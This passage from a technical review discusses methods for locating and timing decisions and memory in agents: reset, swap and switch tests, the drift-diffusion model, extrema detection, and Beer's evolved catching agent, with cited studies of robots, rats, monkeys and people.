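Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure external memory in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. By their definition, an agent externalises memory if it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without the traces in its environment. In a grid world with a hidden goal, a simple agent with 16 learned weights per action earned more reward with the shortest path visible than one with 64 did without it. Agents that could see their own fading trail also met the criterion, clearly at one of the five sizes tested, although nothing rewarded them for leaving a trail. Capacity here means learned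 weights, which store what the agent learns over many trials about reaching the goal. The experiment doesn't measure memory for a choice made within one trial, but the same comparison of visible and hidden traces would work for that too.

### Reset, swap and displacement

A researcher can locate a stored choice by interfering with the network and the body separately. Let h be the network's memory and p the agent's position, each +1 for right and −1 for left. After a cue on the right, both are +1. The three agents below differ only in what determines their turn.

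| The turn follows the sign of | Undisturbed | h reset to 0 | h swapped to −1 | Body displaced to p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | Right | No preference | Left | Right |
| p | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| 2h + p | Right | Right | Left | Right |

A reset alone would suggest that the agent using 2h + p keeps its choice in its position, because p is enough once h is gone. A swap or a displacement alone would suggest that it relies only on h. Showing that the agent has two records and gives more weight to the one in the network requires both a reset and one of the other two tests.

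If clearing the memory during the delay reduces the agent to guessing, the agent was relying on that memory. Na, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *T4CT*, tested this on a robot controller that has to recall things it can no longer see, such as the colour of a hidden cube. Clearing its memory before every call to the controller cut average success on five simulated tasks from 85.6 to 33.2 percent. On one of them, TakeItBack, success fell from 98 to 54 percent, yet a version trained without the memory reached 86 percent. The original controller therefore depended on its memory, but the drop in its success greatly overstates how much TakeItBack requires one.

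A reset can also disrupt something other than the choice. For instance, it can erase the agent's record of how long it has waited, and the agent may then fail to move at all. One way to control for this is to test the agent on a task that requires the same movements but no memory. When Lin and colleagues held enough units at zero, their agents fell to chance on the memory task but kept most of their performance in a version where left was always correct. This suggests that the agents lost the memory, though always going left is also an easier task.

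The timing of a memory reset also matters. In a task with five coloured cubes, Na and colleagues trained a probe to identify the chosen cube from the camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its accuracy was 20 percent, or chance level, when the cubes appeared, and 97 percent two frames later. A single reset after those two frames might therefore change nothing, even if the choice had depended on memory. Repeated resets, by contrast, can cause failure even when the scene already reveals the next movement. In a task of putting an object back, the scene revealed that movement with 98 percent accuracy, but resetting before every call cut success from 100 percent to zero because the controller needed its memory to arrange the scene that way.

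In a swap test, the researcher puts the hidden state from a left trial into a right trial at the same step, leaving the body and the view unchanged. If the agent now goes left, the transplanted state controls the choice. In the cube task, Na and colleagues replaced the memory with one from a trial with a different colour and kept the image and the random noise fixed. Their controller followed the new memory in 95 percent of actions.

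A comparison controller with the same kind of memory did so in only 16 percent. Its memory did contain the colour, which a linear probe read with 97 percent accuracy, but the controller made little use of it. Even with its own memory, it reached the correct cube in only 39 percent of actions. During training it had received partly noised copies of the correct action, which usually revealed the target. A failed swap can therefore mean either that the choice is stored elsewhere or that the agent stores it in the swapped memory but ignores it.

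The swap becomes hard to interpret when the body differs between trials. Putting a "left" state into the network while the robot is leaning right creates a combination of memory and input that may never have occurred in training. The network's output might match either one or neither, and the input may overwrite the transplanted state within a few steps. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) avoids a related problem by having the robot pause in the same pose in every training trial, so that a controller without memory can't infer the answer from the arm's position. Swapping states between two trials with the same choice is another useful control, since any disruption must then come from the swap itself. In an LSTM, the swap has to include the stored cell values.

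Matched situations sometimes arise without intervention. *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) reports that evolved agents took different actions from the same state of the environment, depending on what they had done before. The paper infers from this a memory at least four states deep. The inference holds only if "the same state" covers everything the agent can sense, including its own body.

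Carvalho and Nolfi moved their robots into a position and heading that normally led to another destination. The reactive and slow-unit robots went to the new destination in 98 percent of cases. So although the slow-unit robots had internal memory, their choice of destination did not depend on it. The best fully recurrent robot still reached its original destination in 60 percent of cases. This fell to 20 percent when the researchers held it in the new place for one second, and after three seconds it never reached that destination. Sensory input from the new place probably overwrote the internal record gradually.

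Another recurrent robot had evolved with random shoves in half of its trials. It recovered in most cases even after three seconds, although the two robots' success rates in undisturbed trials did not differ significantly. The push also has to be large enough to put the robot on a course to another destination. After a small push, a reactive robot tends to drift back to its usual course because its reactions to the walls correct the error, and this can look like memory.

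When the agent stores a time, the researcher can change the speed of its memory. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports that rescaling the memory's clock made robots release a button earlier or later. Changing the speed of an LSTM agent's counters in the same way would help show whether they determine when it responds.

### Training a control without recurrence

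A researcher can also train a non-recurrent controller on the same task. If it succeeds, the task doesn't require internal memory. Its success is weak evidence of how a recurrent agent solves the task, because Deverett and colleagues' recurrent and non-recurrent agents used different strategies. The controller's individual units must also have no memory, so removing the connections between them isn't enough, as the slow-unit robots illustrate.

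If an agent fails once its body and surroundings can no longer store the choice, its controller may have lacked memory or may just have been hard to train. Carvalho and Nolfi narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres, for robots 17 centimetres wide, so that a robot's position could no longer store the choice. In most runs, even the best fully recurrent robots then evolved to reach only one of the four destinations, without developing a good internal memory to replace the external one.

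### A choice stored in connection weights

The choice could also be stored in the connection weights, since some agents change them during a trial. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme evolved simulated robots with two linked networks. One turned sensor readings into motor commands, and the other could rewrite the first one's weights whenever a special unit reached an activity of 0.5. In the basic road sign problem, the second network never changed the weights, because the robots could solve the task by following a wall.

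When the robot had to turn away from the light, a light on the right triggered new weights that made it follow the left wall. A light on the left triggered no change, and the robot turned right at the junction using its original weights. In the hardest maze, with two lights before the first junction, the weights changed once per trial. In three of the four combinations of lights, a nearby wall triggered the change, so its timing did not show when the robot responded to the lights. The robot also used the same new weights for three of the combinations. The weights were therefore a better indicator of what the robot would do next than of what it had seen.

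If a change in the weights stores the choice, erasing unit activity leaves the choice intact, so a reset or swap has to include the weights. Na and colleagues cleared and exchanged a memory that consisted of weights updated as the robot worked. The input weights of Nakajima's maze agent also change during a trial, so a reset or swap has to include them too.

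## What do choices and response times reveal on their own?

An observer who can't record the hidden state has two measurements from each trial, the choice and the response time. Dating the decision from these requires a model of how the agent decides. The usual model is the drift-diffusion model, which works like agent A's locking rule in continuous time, with no limit on how long the evidence lasts.

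### The drift-diffusion model

The decision variable x starts at zero. In each short interval Δt it changes by

Δx = m Δt + s √Δt ε

where ε is a new random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The drift m (the letter no longer stands for the motor delay) is the average evidence per second, and s sets the size of the noise. The agent picks right when x reaches a bound at B and left when x reaches −B. If right is correct, so that m is positive, then

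accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mB/s²))

mean decision time = (B/m) tanh(mB/s²)

The second formula follows from the first. Since x rises by m per second on average, its average value at the end of a decision is m times the mean decision time. Because x always ends at B or −B, that average is also B times the difference between the proportions of correct and wrong choices. By the first formula, this difference is tanh(mB/s²). Setting the two expressions for the average equal and dividing by m gives the second formula.

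With m = B = s = 1 and time in seconds, the agent is right in 88 percent of trials and wrong in 12 percent. The difference is 0.76, so a decision takes 0.76 seconds on average. Adding 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, for sensing and producing the movement, gives a mean response time of 1.06 seconds. Raising the bound to 2 increases accuracy to 98 percent but lengthens the mean decision time to 1.93 seconds.

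### From response time to decision time

Going the other way is harder. Doubling m, B and s together changes neither accuracy nor decision time, so researchers usually fix s at 1. That leaves three unknowns (m, B and the non-decision time), and trials of a single difficulty supply only two averages. Here are two agents that such trials can't tell apart:

| | m = 1, B = 1 | m = 2, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
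| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 s | 0.19 s |
| Non-decision time | 0.30 s | 0.87 s |
| Mean response time | 1.06 s | 1.06 s |
| Mean response time if m doubles | 0.78 s | 0.99 s |

As the last row shows, varying the difficulty solves this problem. *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision* (Palmer, Huk and Shadlen, 2005) describes how stronger stimuli make judgments both faster and more accurate. As the evidence gets stronger, decision time shrinks towards zero and the response time approaches the non-decision time.

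Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues measured non-decision time more directly in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (2020). They showed six people dots that all moved the same way and asked them to respond as fast as they could without making mistakes. Non-decision time averaged between 326 and 420 milliseconds, depending on the person, and its standard deviation across trials was 36 to 79 milliseconds. Subtracting a person's average from one response time therefore dates that decision only to within several tens of milliseconds. The resulting date also tends to be early, because the measured average includes the little time it takes to judge even an obvious direction.

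The motor part of the delay isn't entirely independent of the decision either. Kamari Songhorabadi, Sulpizio and Scaltritti (2025), in *Dissociating premotor and motor components of response times*, recorded the thumb muscles of 46 people who pressed a button to classify letter strings as words or non-words. The muscle became active roughly 130 milliseconds before the button press was complete. Muscle activity began about 80 milliseconds sooner for words than for non-words, an advantage that grew to 154 milliseconds when most strings were words and disappeared when most were not. The motor part, from muscle activity to the completed press, was also faster for words, but only by about 4 milliseconds, whatever the proportion of words. An error of 4 milliseconds hardly matters for dating a decision, but the stable difference suggests that some processing related to the decision continues after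 the muscle becomes active and isn't just a leftover of earlier processing.

### What a go signal removes

Suppose the evidence lasts three seconds and the agent must wait for a signal before moving. When people know the response in advance, the delay after the signal mainly reflects the time needed to start the movement, as *Response triggering by an acoustic stimulus increases with stimulus intensity* explains. The observer can therefore use only the agent's accuracy.

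An agent with m = B = s = 1 will almost always reach a bound within three seconds, and it will be right 88 percent of the time. If an agent has no bound, like agent B, its total after T seconds has an average of mT and a standard deviation of s√T. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(m√T/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve less than z standard deviations above its mean. With s = 1 and weaker evidence, m = 0.68, this agent is also right 88 percent of the time after three seconds. It uses the evidence for all three seconds, whereas the first agent stops using it after 0.76 seconds on average.

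Varying the length of the display recovers some of the information about decision timing that the delay hides. As the display gets longer, the accuracy of the agent with a bound levels off once it has finished nearly all its decisions, while the agent without a bound keeps improving. A plateau therefore seems to indicate early commitment, and the display length at which it begins seems to show roughly when the agent commits. This works only if the agent accumulates evidence.

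### Waiting for one extreme sample

An agent that doesn't accumulate evidence can match the accumulating agent's average speed and accuracy. In extrema detection, the agent looks at one sample of evidence at a time, forgets each sample that isn't extreme enough, and chooses as soon as one is. Suppose it takes a sample every 10 milliseconds, and each has a 1.16 percent chance of passing the threshold for right, the correct side, and a 0.16 percent chance of passing the threshold for left. On average, it chooses after 1/0.0132, or about 76, samples, which take 0.76 seconds. It chooses correctly in 1.16/1.32, or 88 percent, of trials.

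Extrema detection, however, needs cleaner evidence. In this example, the average sample has to lie 0.34 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.1 for the accumulator. An observer who sees only behaviour usually doesn't know how clean the evidence is inside the agent, and so can't use this difference to tell the two apart.

Stine and colleagues simulated both strategies and found that each could produce behavior resembling the other's. If a display ends before an extreme sample arrives, their detector guesses. It guesses less often on longer displays, so accuracy rises with viewing time and then levels off, much as it does for a bounded accumulator. The detector could even produce a flat psychophysical kernel, which suggests that evidence from the whole display counted equally, although each choice depended on a single sample or, when it guessed, on none.

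When the simulated agents could respond in their own time, the two models also produced similar full distributions of response times. With 100 trials at each level of difficulty, 63 of 200 simulated data sets gave no strong support to either model. Yet when both models are fitted to the same response times, extrema detection gives a non-decision time that is typically 50 to 150 milliseconds longer, and so an earlier decision.

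To distinguish the strategies, the researchers gave their six participants two kinds of trial, one with free responses and one with displays of varying duration. They fixed the non-decision time at its measured value and required a single value for evidence quality to fit both kinds of trial. Extrema detection then failed at least one test for every participant. Accumulation without loss did well for three participants. Two others seemed to accumulate with a leak, losing old evidence with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, and none of the models fitted the sixth.

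The later paper *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* compared the strategies in data from monkeys, rats and humans, and found that accumulation explained behaviour better in all three species. Unusually strong samples did not have the outsized influence on choices that extrema detection predicts. These results are weak evidence about a newly trained artificial agent, which could have learned either strategy.

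Even a good fit to the drift-diffusion model reveals little about the underlying mechanism. Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models of choices between two options and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model.

### Movements that a timer starts

All these models assume that the evidence triggers the movement. Hernández-Navarro, Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues (2021), in *Proactive and reactive accumulation-to-bound processes compete during perceptual decisions*, found that this was often false for rats. A rat put its nose in a central port and waited 300 milliseconds for a mixture of two sounds. It then left the port, which stopped the sound, and put its nose in a port on the left or right, depending on which sound was more intense. The response time ran from the start of the sound until the rat left the central port.

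For roughly the first 95 milliseconds after the sound began, the timing of departures did not depend on how clear the sound was. These early departures made up about 35 percent of responses, though the share varied widely between rats. The rats still chose the correct side more often than chance, and more often still when the sound was clearer, so these choices were not pure guesses. The researchers' explanation is that turning to a side port takes about 300 milliseconds, so a rat could set off, finish processing the sound it had just heard, and settle on a side along the way. Subtracting a non-decision time from these response times would put the decision before the sound.

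In their model, two processes race, and whichever reaches its bound first triggers the movement. One is an ordinary drift-diffusion process that starts with the sound. The other is a timer that starts when the rat enters the port and climbs towards its own bound, whatever the rat hears. If the timer finishes first, the rat goes to the side that the evidence favours once it has processed all the sound it heard.

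The researchers tested this by leaving out the sound in 10 percent of trials in one group of rats. The timer alone, with settings estimated from trials with sound, predicted when the rats left. When the sound came 150 milliseconds late, the timer still triggered most departures, and the sound triggered a small cluster of later ones. When the sound came early, the rats responded more slowly than the model predicted. To match their responses, the researchers had to give the model a longer delay before accumulation began, so the two processes may not be completely separate.

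The timer also explained why rats slowed down during a session. When the timer was allowed to run more slowly as the animals grew tired and full, the model reproduced the slowdown without any change to the accumulation process. Someone using only the standard model might have concluded that the rats had raised their bound and were deliberating for longer.

An agent that must wait out a fixed delay is an extreme case. In the simplest task that Jarne and colleagues gave their networks, the correct response time was the same for every choice. Any remaining variation in response time would reflect how the network keeps time.

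### Preparing a movement and starting it

People also seem to time the start of a movement separately from preparing it, even when nothing requires them to wait. In *Response to Weinberg Journal Club*, Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer defend this view, based on experiments they published in 2016. Participants reached for one of eight targets as soon as it appeared, starting after 212 milliseconds on average. In another condition, they had to start moving on the last of four tones, and the target appeared at an unpredictable moment up to 300 milliseconds before that tone, so they had to begin some movements before they had prepared them.

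Let F(t) be the share of trials in which the movement is ready t milliseconds after the target appears. If people reach in a random direction before that and are 95 percent accurate afterwards, then

accuracy at t = 0.95 F(t) + (1/8)(1 − F(t))

An accuracy of 54 percent would mean that half the movements were ready. The experimenters estimated that preparation took about 130 milliseconds on average and ended nearly 80 milliseconds before people normally moved.

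Errors in the free condition clustered among the fastest responses, as they would if people sometimes started before they had finished preparing. A fixed pause after preparation would produce the same gap, but then fast responses should be as accurate as slow ones. In a second experiment, the experimenters tightened the deadline for starting to 186 milliseconds, and errors rose from 3 to 24 percent. They predicted each person's error rates from F(t) and that person's start times, assuming that the two were independent. Predicted and actual error rates had a correlation of 0.94, so pressure made people start sooner without preparing any faster.

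Weinberg objected that people adjust their response times to a task's difficulty, which seems to require that when they start depends at least partly on preparation. Haith and colleagues replied that premature errors would be hard to explain if that were so. Both observations could hold if people learn roughly how long preparation takes and set their usual starting time accordingly, but can't check on any single trial whether they are ready.

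That usual starting time can persist after it is no longer needed. In an experiment in *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations*, participants who had practised a task that required more planning kept responding late after a cue had made the planning unnecessary. The paper attributes the delay to a habit of starting late.

Recordings from monkeys limit how separate preparing a movement and starting it can be. Lara reports in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* that a preparatory state came before every kind of reach tested, whether the monkey waited for a signal, chose its own moment or reacted at once, though preparation could take surprisingly little time. A movement may need preparation but not start as soon as preparation ends.

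*Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation* reports that a startlingly loud sound released planned movements up to 1.5 seconds before people meant to make them, often against their will. In a choice task, a movement released this way would show which option the person had prepared at that moment, but not whether they had committed to it. Experimenters can run a similar test on an artificial agent by giving the go signal early in some trials.

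### Variation that does not come from the evidence

In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for the sources of variation in two monkeys' response times. The monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and reached for the matching target as soon as they were ready. Across 51 recording sessions, the difficulty of the checkerboard explained only about 6 percent of the variance in response time. Adding the activity of premotor neurons from just before the checkerboard appeared raised the figure to nearly 14 percent.

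The same early activity did not predict the choice. A decoder using this activity identified the choice correctly 50.08 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One source of the early variation was the previous trial. The monkeys took an average of 487 milliseconds to make a correct choice after an error, compared with 446 milliseconds after a correct choice.

This part of the response time may still be related to the decision. When the early activity was in its "slow" state, signals that distinguished the two choices also grew more slowly after the checkerboard appeared, so the monkeys may really have decided later in those trials. But an observer who assumed that a late response meant weak evidence would often have been wrong.

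Response times vary even when there are no alternatives to weigh. Hauser, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Motor selection dynamics in FEF explain the reaction time variance of saccades*, report extremely variable delays in eye movements towards a single target, and trace them to how the frontal eye field, an area that controls gaze, selects a movement. Herikstad (2024), in *Reaction time variability in a delayed memory saccade task*, reports similar variability in recurrent networks that had to remember a target's location and look at it after a delay. The right answer was never in doubt. Some units encoded the remembered target, and some encoded the coming action just before and during the movement. Variation in the transition from memory to action could therefore change the response time long after the choice was settled.

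Other recurrent networks take longer because the problem is harder. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* describes networks that recognise images and answer once their confidence passes a threshold, so their response times differ from image to image. If a recurrent agent's response times vary, we can't tell from that alone which kind of agent it is.

### Difficulty that shows after the wait

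If a decision is complete before the go signal, its difficulty should have little effect on the response that follows. In *Linking Perception, Cognition, and Action* (Méndez, Pérez and colleagues, 2014), twenty people judged whether the interval between two stimuli, from 450 to 920 milliseconds long, was short or long. After a one-second wait, two targets appeared, one for each answer, and the participants moved a cursor to one of them. Difficulty still had an effect after the wait, as participants were slower to start and to complete the movement when the interval was close to the boundary between short and long.

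People may still have been deciding when the targets appeared. The researchers' own model works this way. It stores the interval as a graded value during the wait, much as a leaky line attractor would, and settles into one of two stable states only after the targets appear. Values near the middle take longer to settle. When the targets were close together, people started moving sooner and took longer to reach them, which might mean that they decided on the way.

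But people may also have settled on "short" or "long" during the wait and held the harder answers less firmly. Either way, they could not have prepared the whole movement, because they didn't know where the targets would be. They had to turn their answer into a direction at the end, and that step could be slower when they were less confident. A switch test, which presents new evidence during the wait, could show whether the answer could still change.

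## Does switching the evidence partway show when the choice became fixed?

A switch test, which reverses the evidence partway through a trial, can be turned into a measurement of commitment time. Running it many times, with all the evidence after step t reversed, gives an estimate of

C(t) = P(choice unchanged when the evidence reverses after step t)

The estimated commitment time is the earliest t from which C stays above a stated level, such as 0.95, until the end of the trial. C must stay above the level because it can rise past it and then fall back.

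If an agent always goes right regardless of the evidence, C = 1 from the start, which is correct because its choice was fixed before the trial began. But C also reaches 1 in any noise-free agent when the evidence runs out, because there is no evidence left to reverse. The test therefore gives a commitment time even for an agent that never locks its choice.

### How hard to push

In the example trial, agents A and B receive +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. If the experimenter replaces every input after step t with −1, the test gives the commitment times found earlier, step 5 for A and step 6 for B.

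If the replacement is −2 at every step, a switch after step 6 takes B's total from 4 to −2, and a switch after step 7 takes it from 3 to −1. B goes right only if the switch comes after step 8 or later. Here are the results for four kinds of reversal:

| Evidence after the switch | A appears fixed after | B appears fixed after |
|---|---|---|
| Each remaining piece changes sign | Step 4 | Step 4 |
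| −1 at every step | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| −2 at every step | Step 5 | Step 8 |
| −5 at every step | Step 5 | Step 9 |

The first row is wrong about A, which had not locked by step 4. The five pieces after step 4 add up to only +1, so reversing their signs lowers the total from 2 at step 4 to 1 at the end, and both agents still go right. When evidence is noisy, reversing its signs may not produce strong enough opposing evidence to test whether the choice is fixed.

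The other rows suggest a way to tell the agents apart. A's commitment time is the same at every push strength, while B's gets later as the push gets stronger. Seeing this difference requires testing more than one strength.

A real network may fall between the two. The self-exciting unit described earlier, with an input u added, follows h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u). Once it has settled at 0.96, a constant input of −0.5 lowers its activity to about 0.80 but never reverses its sign. A constant input of −0.6 reverses the sign after 12 steps, and an input of −2 reverses it in one. Weak opposing evidence therefore can't change the unit's choice however long it lasts, but stronger evidence can if it lasts long enough.

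### Running the same trial twice

In an animal experiment, nobody can observe what the animal would have chosen in the same trial without the switch. The experimenter has to compare different trials, and the choices in these can differ for reasons unrelated to the switch. Suppose internal noise makes an animal choose wrongly in 12 percent of trials, independently each time. Two trials with identical evidence and no switch would then end in the same choice only 79 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). C could therefore never reach 0.95 if it were measured by pairing trials in this way.

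The experimenter can instead count how often the animal follows the original evidence, but this also describes a group of trials. If half the choices still follow the original evidence after a switch at a given moment, the animal may have committed by then in half of the trials and been undecided in the others, or it may have been equally undecided in all of them.

With a simulated agent, the researcher can save everything at step t: the hidden state, any weights that change during the trial, the positions of the body and the objects, and the state of the random number generator. The researcher can then run the rest of the trial twice, once with the original evidence and once with the reversed evidence. Since both runs use the same random numbers, only the evidence can make the choices differ. C is then 0 or 1 for each trial, and each trial has its own commitment time. Repeating both runs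 with fresh random numbers shows how much the outcome also depends on noise after step t.

If the agent can move, the researcher has to rerun the environment rather than replay recorded sensor readings, because the agent may move differently after a switch and so get different readings.

### An agent whose commitment comes and goes

Beer ran a switch test of this kind on an agent that moves throughout the trial. The agent has a round body 30 units wide and slides left and right while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles, which are 30 units wide, and avoid diamonds, which have 30-unit sides and so are about 42 units wide. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray that hits the object produces a stronger input the closer the object is.

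The controller is a continuous-time recurrent network of 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons feed five fully interconnected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's horizontal velocity. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the weights, biases and time constants, selecting for agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored 97 percent on average over 10,000 random trials.

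This agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent sits under a circle, but with a diamond it eventually makes a large movement away. The two paths look alike until the agent's second reversal, when it moves back towards a circle but only pauses with a diamond before moving further away. The agent relies mainly on the object's width, and the boundary between catching and avoiding is at about 33 units.

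To find out when the agent decided, Beer changed a circle into a diamond, or a diamond into a circle, at later and later moments and recorded where the agent ended up. As the change came later, the outcome switched back and forth several times between matching the new object and matching the old one. This happened from all twelve starting positions tested. If commitment were a single event, the outcome would have switched only once, from matching the new object to matching the old one.

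With circles, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object, then mostly committed to catching during the first sweep. During later sweeps it was uncommitted again, except around when it reversed direction. It became largely committed for good only at the last reversal, near time 38. With diamonds, the pattern was less clear. The agent was fairly committed to avoiding by the pause near time 27, but this commitment also wavered during the final sweep.

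Beer concluded that a stable decision exists only when the agent has almost finished expressing it, and that it makes little sense to place the decision before the behaviour. In this view, the decision is a process that lasts the whole interaction.

The network's dynamics explain why the outcome changes so often. For each position of the object, Beer calculated the horizontal velocity at which the agent would settle if the object stayed there. The resulting map for each shape has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the middle and swings back, which produces the sweeps. Changing a circle into a diamond replaces one map with the other in mid-swing. The outcome then depends on the object's position and the network's state at that moment, so a switch slightly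 earlier or later can have the opposite result.

A dip in C may therefore mean only that the new object arrived when it could redirect the swing, not that the agent had made a decision and then abandoned it. Beer found nothing in the interneurons that corresponded straightforwardly to the decision, since they were active at several points in both kinds of trial.

An unchanged outcome is also ambiguous. When Beer held objects still at a vertical distance of 75 units, the agent centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 units it centred diamonds and avoided circles. If the experimenter changes a circle into a diamond at very close range and the agent still catches it, the agent may have ignored the change, or it may have responded as it normally does to a diamond at that distance.

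Disturbing the network can show whether something other than the evidence can still change the outcome. Beer cut the connection from one interneuron to another just as circles entered the central stopping region on the final sweep. The agent overshot and then avoided the circles. A change inside the network could therefore still alter the choice at that late stage, even though the object stayed the same.

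### Objections to Beer's criterion

The philosopher Andy Clark disputed the criterion in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary in the same journal issue. He points out that Beer counts something as a decision only if it is close to irreversible. But people often make firm decisions and later change them, sometimes without any new information, and Clark sees no reason to deny that the first decision was real.

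Suppose an agent settles on left at step 3 and, with no new evidence, changes to right at step 7. The switch test compares only final choices, so it can't detect the earlier preference. It can date commitment in the sense used here, but anyone who counts the agent's first firm preference as its decision needs a different method.

Clark also argues that Beer's agent has no gap between judging and acting, because one small network does both. A child playing a video game version of the task might realise partway through a move that it is wrong but be unable to stop. The movement would then be a poor guide to the child's judgement.

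Two other commentators, de Pinedo and Noble, urge Beer to go further in the opposite direction in *Mind/body problems?*. They regard knowledge and meaning, like perception and action, as features of the agent and its surroundings together, so they would not expect to find the decision inside the network. They still want to describe the agent as a circle catcher, because the equations alone would not reveal what its behaviour is for. The switch test fits their position because it reruns the body and the object along with the network.

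It is uncertain how far Beer's result applies even to similar agents. Beer analysed one evolved controller in detail and noted that nobody had yet compared it with others that solve the same task. In *Decisions and noise*, a further commentary, Di Paolo and Harvey used a version of the task in which the objects varied in size. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) reports that these agents learned to discriminate by shape instead of width. Agents that use different features may commit at different times.

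Di Paolo and Iizuka also built a variant in which part of the choice clearly comes before the behaviour. They evolved an agent that catches circles when an extra input is 0 and diamonds when it is 1. They then connected that input to a separate circuit of two neurons, whose activity oscillates while nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles into a high or low state, depending on the phase of its oscillation, and this state determines which shape the agent catches.

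Di Paolo and Iizuka reject this design as a model of autonomy, because the circuit might as well be in another room, sending instructions by remote control. The design is still a useful counterexample for dating a decision, because the agent's goal is set when the object comes into view, before the agent has finished working out the object's shape. Changing the object in mid-fall would test how the agent works out the shape, but to test how the goal is set, the researcher would have to change the state of the two-neuron circuit.

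### Agents that have to wait

Beer's conclusion may not hold for agents that must wait before moving. The falling object in Beer's task is always in view, so the agent never has to remember it, and Beer acknowledges that this makes the task a limited test. Beer's agent also moves from the start, so there is no period when its choice could be fixed but not yet expressed. Agent A has such a period, from step 5 to step 12.

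B is harder to classify because its evidence ends at step 9. The experimenter has to extend the switch test into the wait by presenting contrary evidence at steps 10 and 11. If B's network has stopped taking in evidence, its choice will stay the same however strong the contrary evidence is. If it is still adding up its inputs, two pieces of −2 will take its total from 3 to −1, and B will go left. In that case B was open to new evidence until it moved, and Beer's conclusion would hold for it despite the wait. Late changes are possible in trained networks too, as Wispinski and colleagues report that theirs learned to change their choices when new information arrived.

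The result needs some caution if the agent never received evidence during the delay in training, because the unfamiliar input might disrupt its memory without acting as evidence. One check is to present evidence of the same size that supports the original choice. If that also reverses the choice, the reversal is due to disruption.

### Conflicting signs in a maze

Nakajima (2014), in *Dynamics Underneath Symbols*, evolved simulated agents on a version of the road sign problem, which has a delay between the cue and the choice. The agents moved through a T-shaped maze on a grid. A token in the corridor indicated left or right and could appear at any of 30 positions before the junction. The agent saw only its own square and the eight around it, so it lost sight of the token soon after passing it. In some trials both the left and right tokens were present, and the agent earned the same reward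 for going either way.

Nakajima compared the best agent from generation 100 with the best from generation 1,500. The later agent responded correctly to single tokens at every position. When it met two conflicting tokens, it followed the first, except when they were as far apart as possible, when it went left. This looks like early commitment, in which the first token fixed the choice and the second had no effect even though it came before the turn.

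However, the agent was not penalized for ignoring the second token, since evolution rewarded either turn. An agent that had to follow the most recent token might have remained able to change its choice. The agent's body may also have helped preserve the choice, because the agent used the right-hand wall to change direction when it had to go left.

The earlier agent's choice varied with the distance between the tokens and did not simply follow their order. When the tokens were up to 8 squares apart, it went left whichever came first. At 8 to 27 squares it went each way about half the time, and at 27 to 30 it went right, again whichever came first.

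When the tokens are close together, this agent would end up choosing left whichever way the evidence switched. A switch from left to right would therefore make it seem committed, while a switch from right to left would make it seem still able to change its choice. Experimenters need to test both directions, or they may mistake a preference for one side for commitment.

Nakajima also added random amounts of up to 0.5 to the network's starting values, which were normally all 0.5. With no token present, the earlier agent always went right without noise, but did so in only about 60 percent of runs at the highest noise level. The later agent still always went right. When it met conflicting tokens, noise affected its choice only if the left token came first, which required it to turn left instead of right as usual. Since the noise was present before either token, this test measures how reliably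 the first token sets the choice. Measuring how well the choice then withstands noise would require adding noise between the first token and the junction.

### When later evidence is stronger

The definition of commitment time assumes that a choice becomes harder to change as the trial goes on. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, found the reverse in a simulated robot that chose between two kinds of light. The robot's recurrent network could change its own weights. Over 100 successive pairs of lights, the robot approached the same kind for long stretches and changed its preference only four times.

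The researchers took one trial in which the robot reached light A after about 750 time steps. They reran it from the same starting conditions, swapping the positions of the lights at a different moment each time. After an early swap, the robot sought out light A in its new position. After later swaps, the outcome depended on which way the robot was facing. Swaps around step 340 had mixed outcomes, and after step 350 the robot stayed with light B, which the swap had placed close by.

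If C is the probability that the robot still chooses light A, C starts high and falls later, so the usual rule would give no commitment time until the trial was nearly over. But the late swaps were also much stronger, because a nearby light produces a larger input than a distant one. A fair comparison would require dimming light B after a late swap so that its input was no stronger than after an early one.

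To check that the early result reflected a lasting preference, the researchers removed light A and left only light B, either in its own place or in A's. At most of the early removal times, the robot did not approach B, although evolution had rewarded it for approaching any single light. When only A remained, in B's place, the robot found it. A light at that distance was therefore strong enough to guide the robot, which probably failed to approach B because it preferred A.

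### The psychophysical kernel

Animal experimenters can't rerun a trial, but they can calculate a psychophysical kernel from ordinary trials with noisy evidence. *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* defines it as a difference between two averages:

K(t) = (average evidence at time t in trials that end in right) − (average evidence at time t in trials that end in left)

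If evidence at time t does not influence the choice, the averages are equal and K(t) is zero. A positive K(t) means that evidence for right at time t makes the agent more likely to go right.

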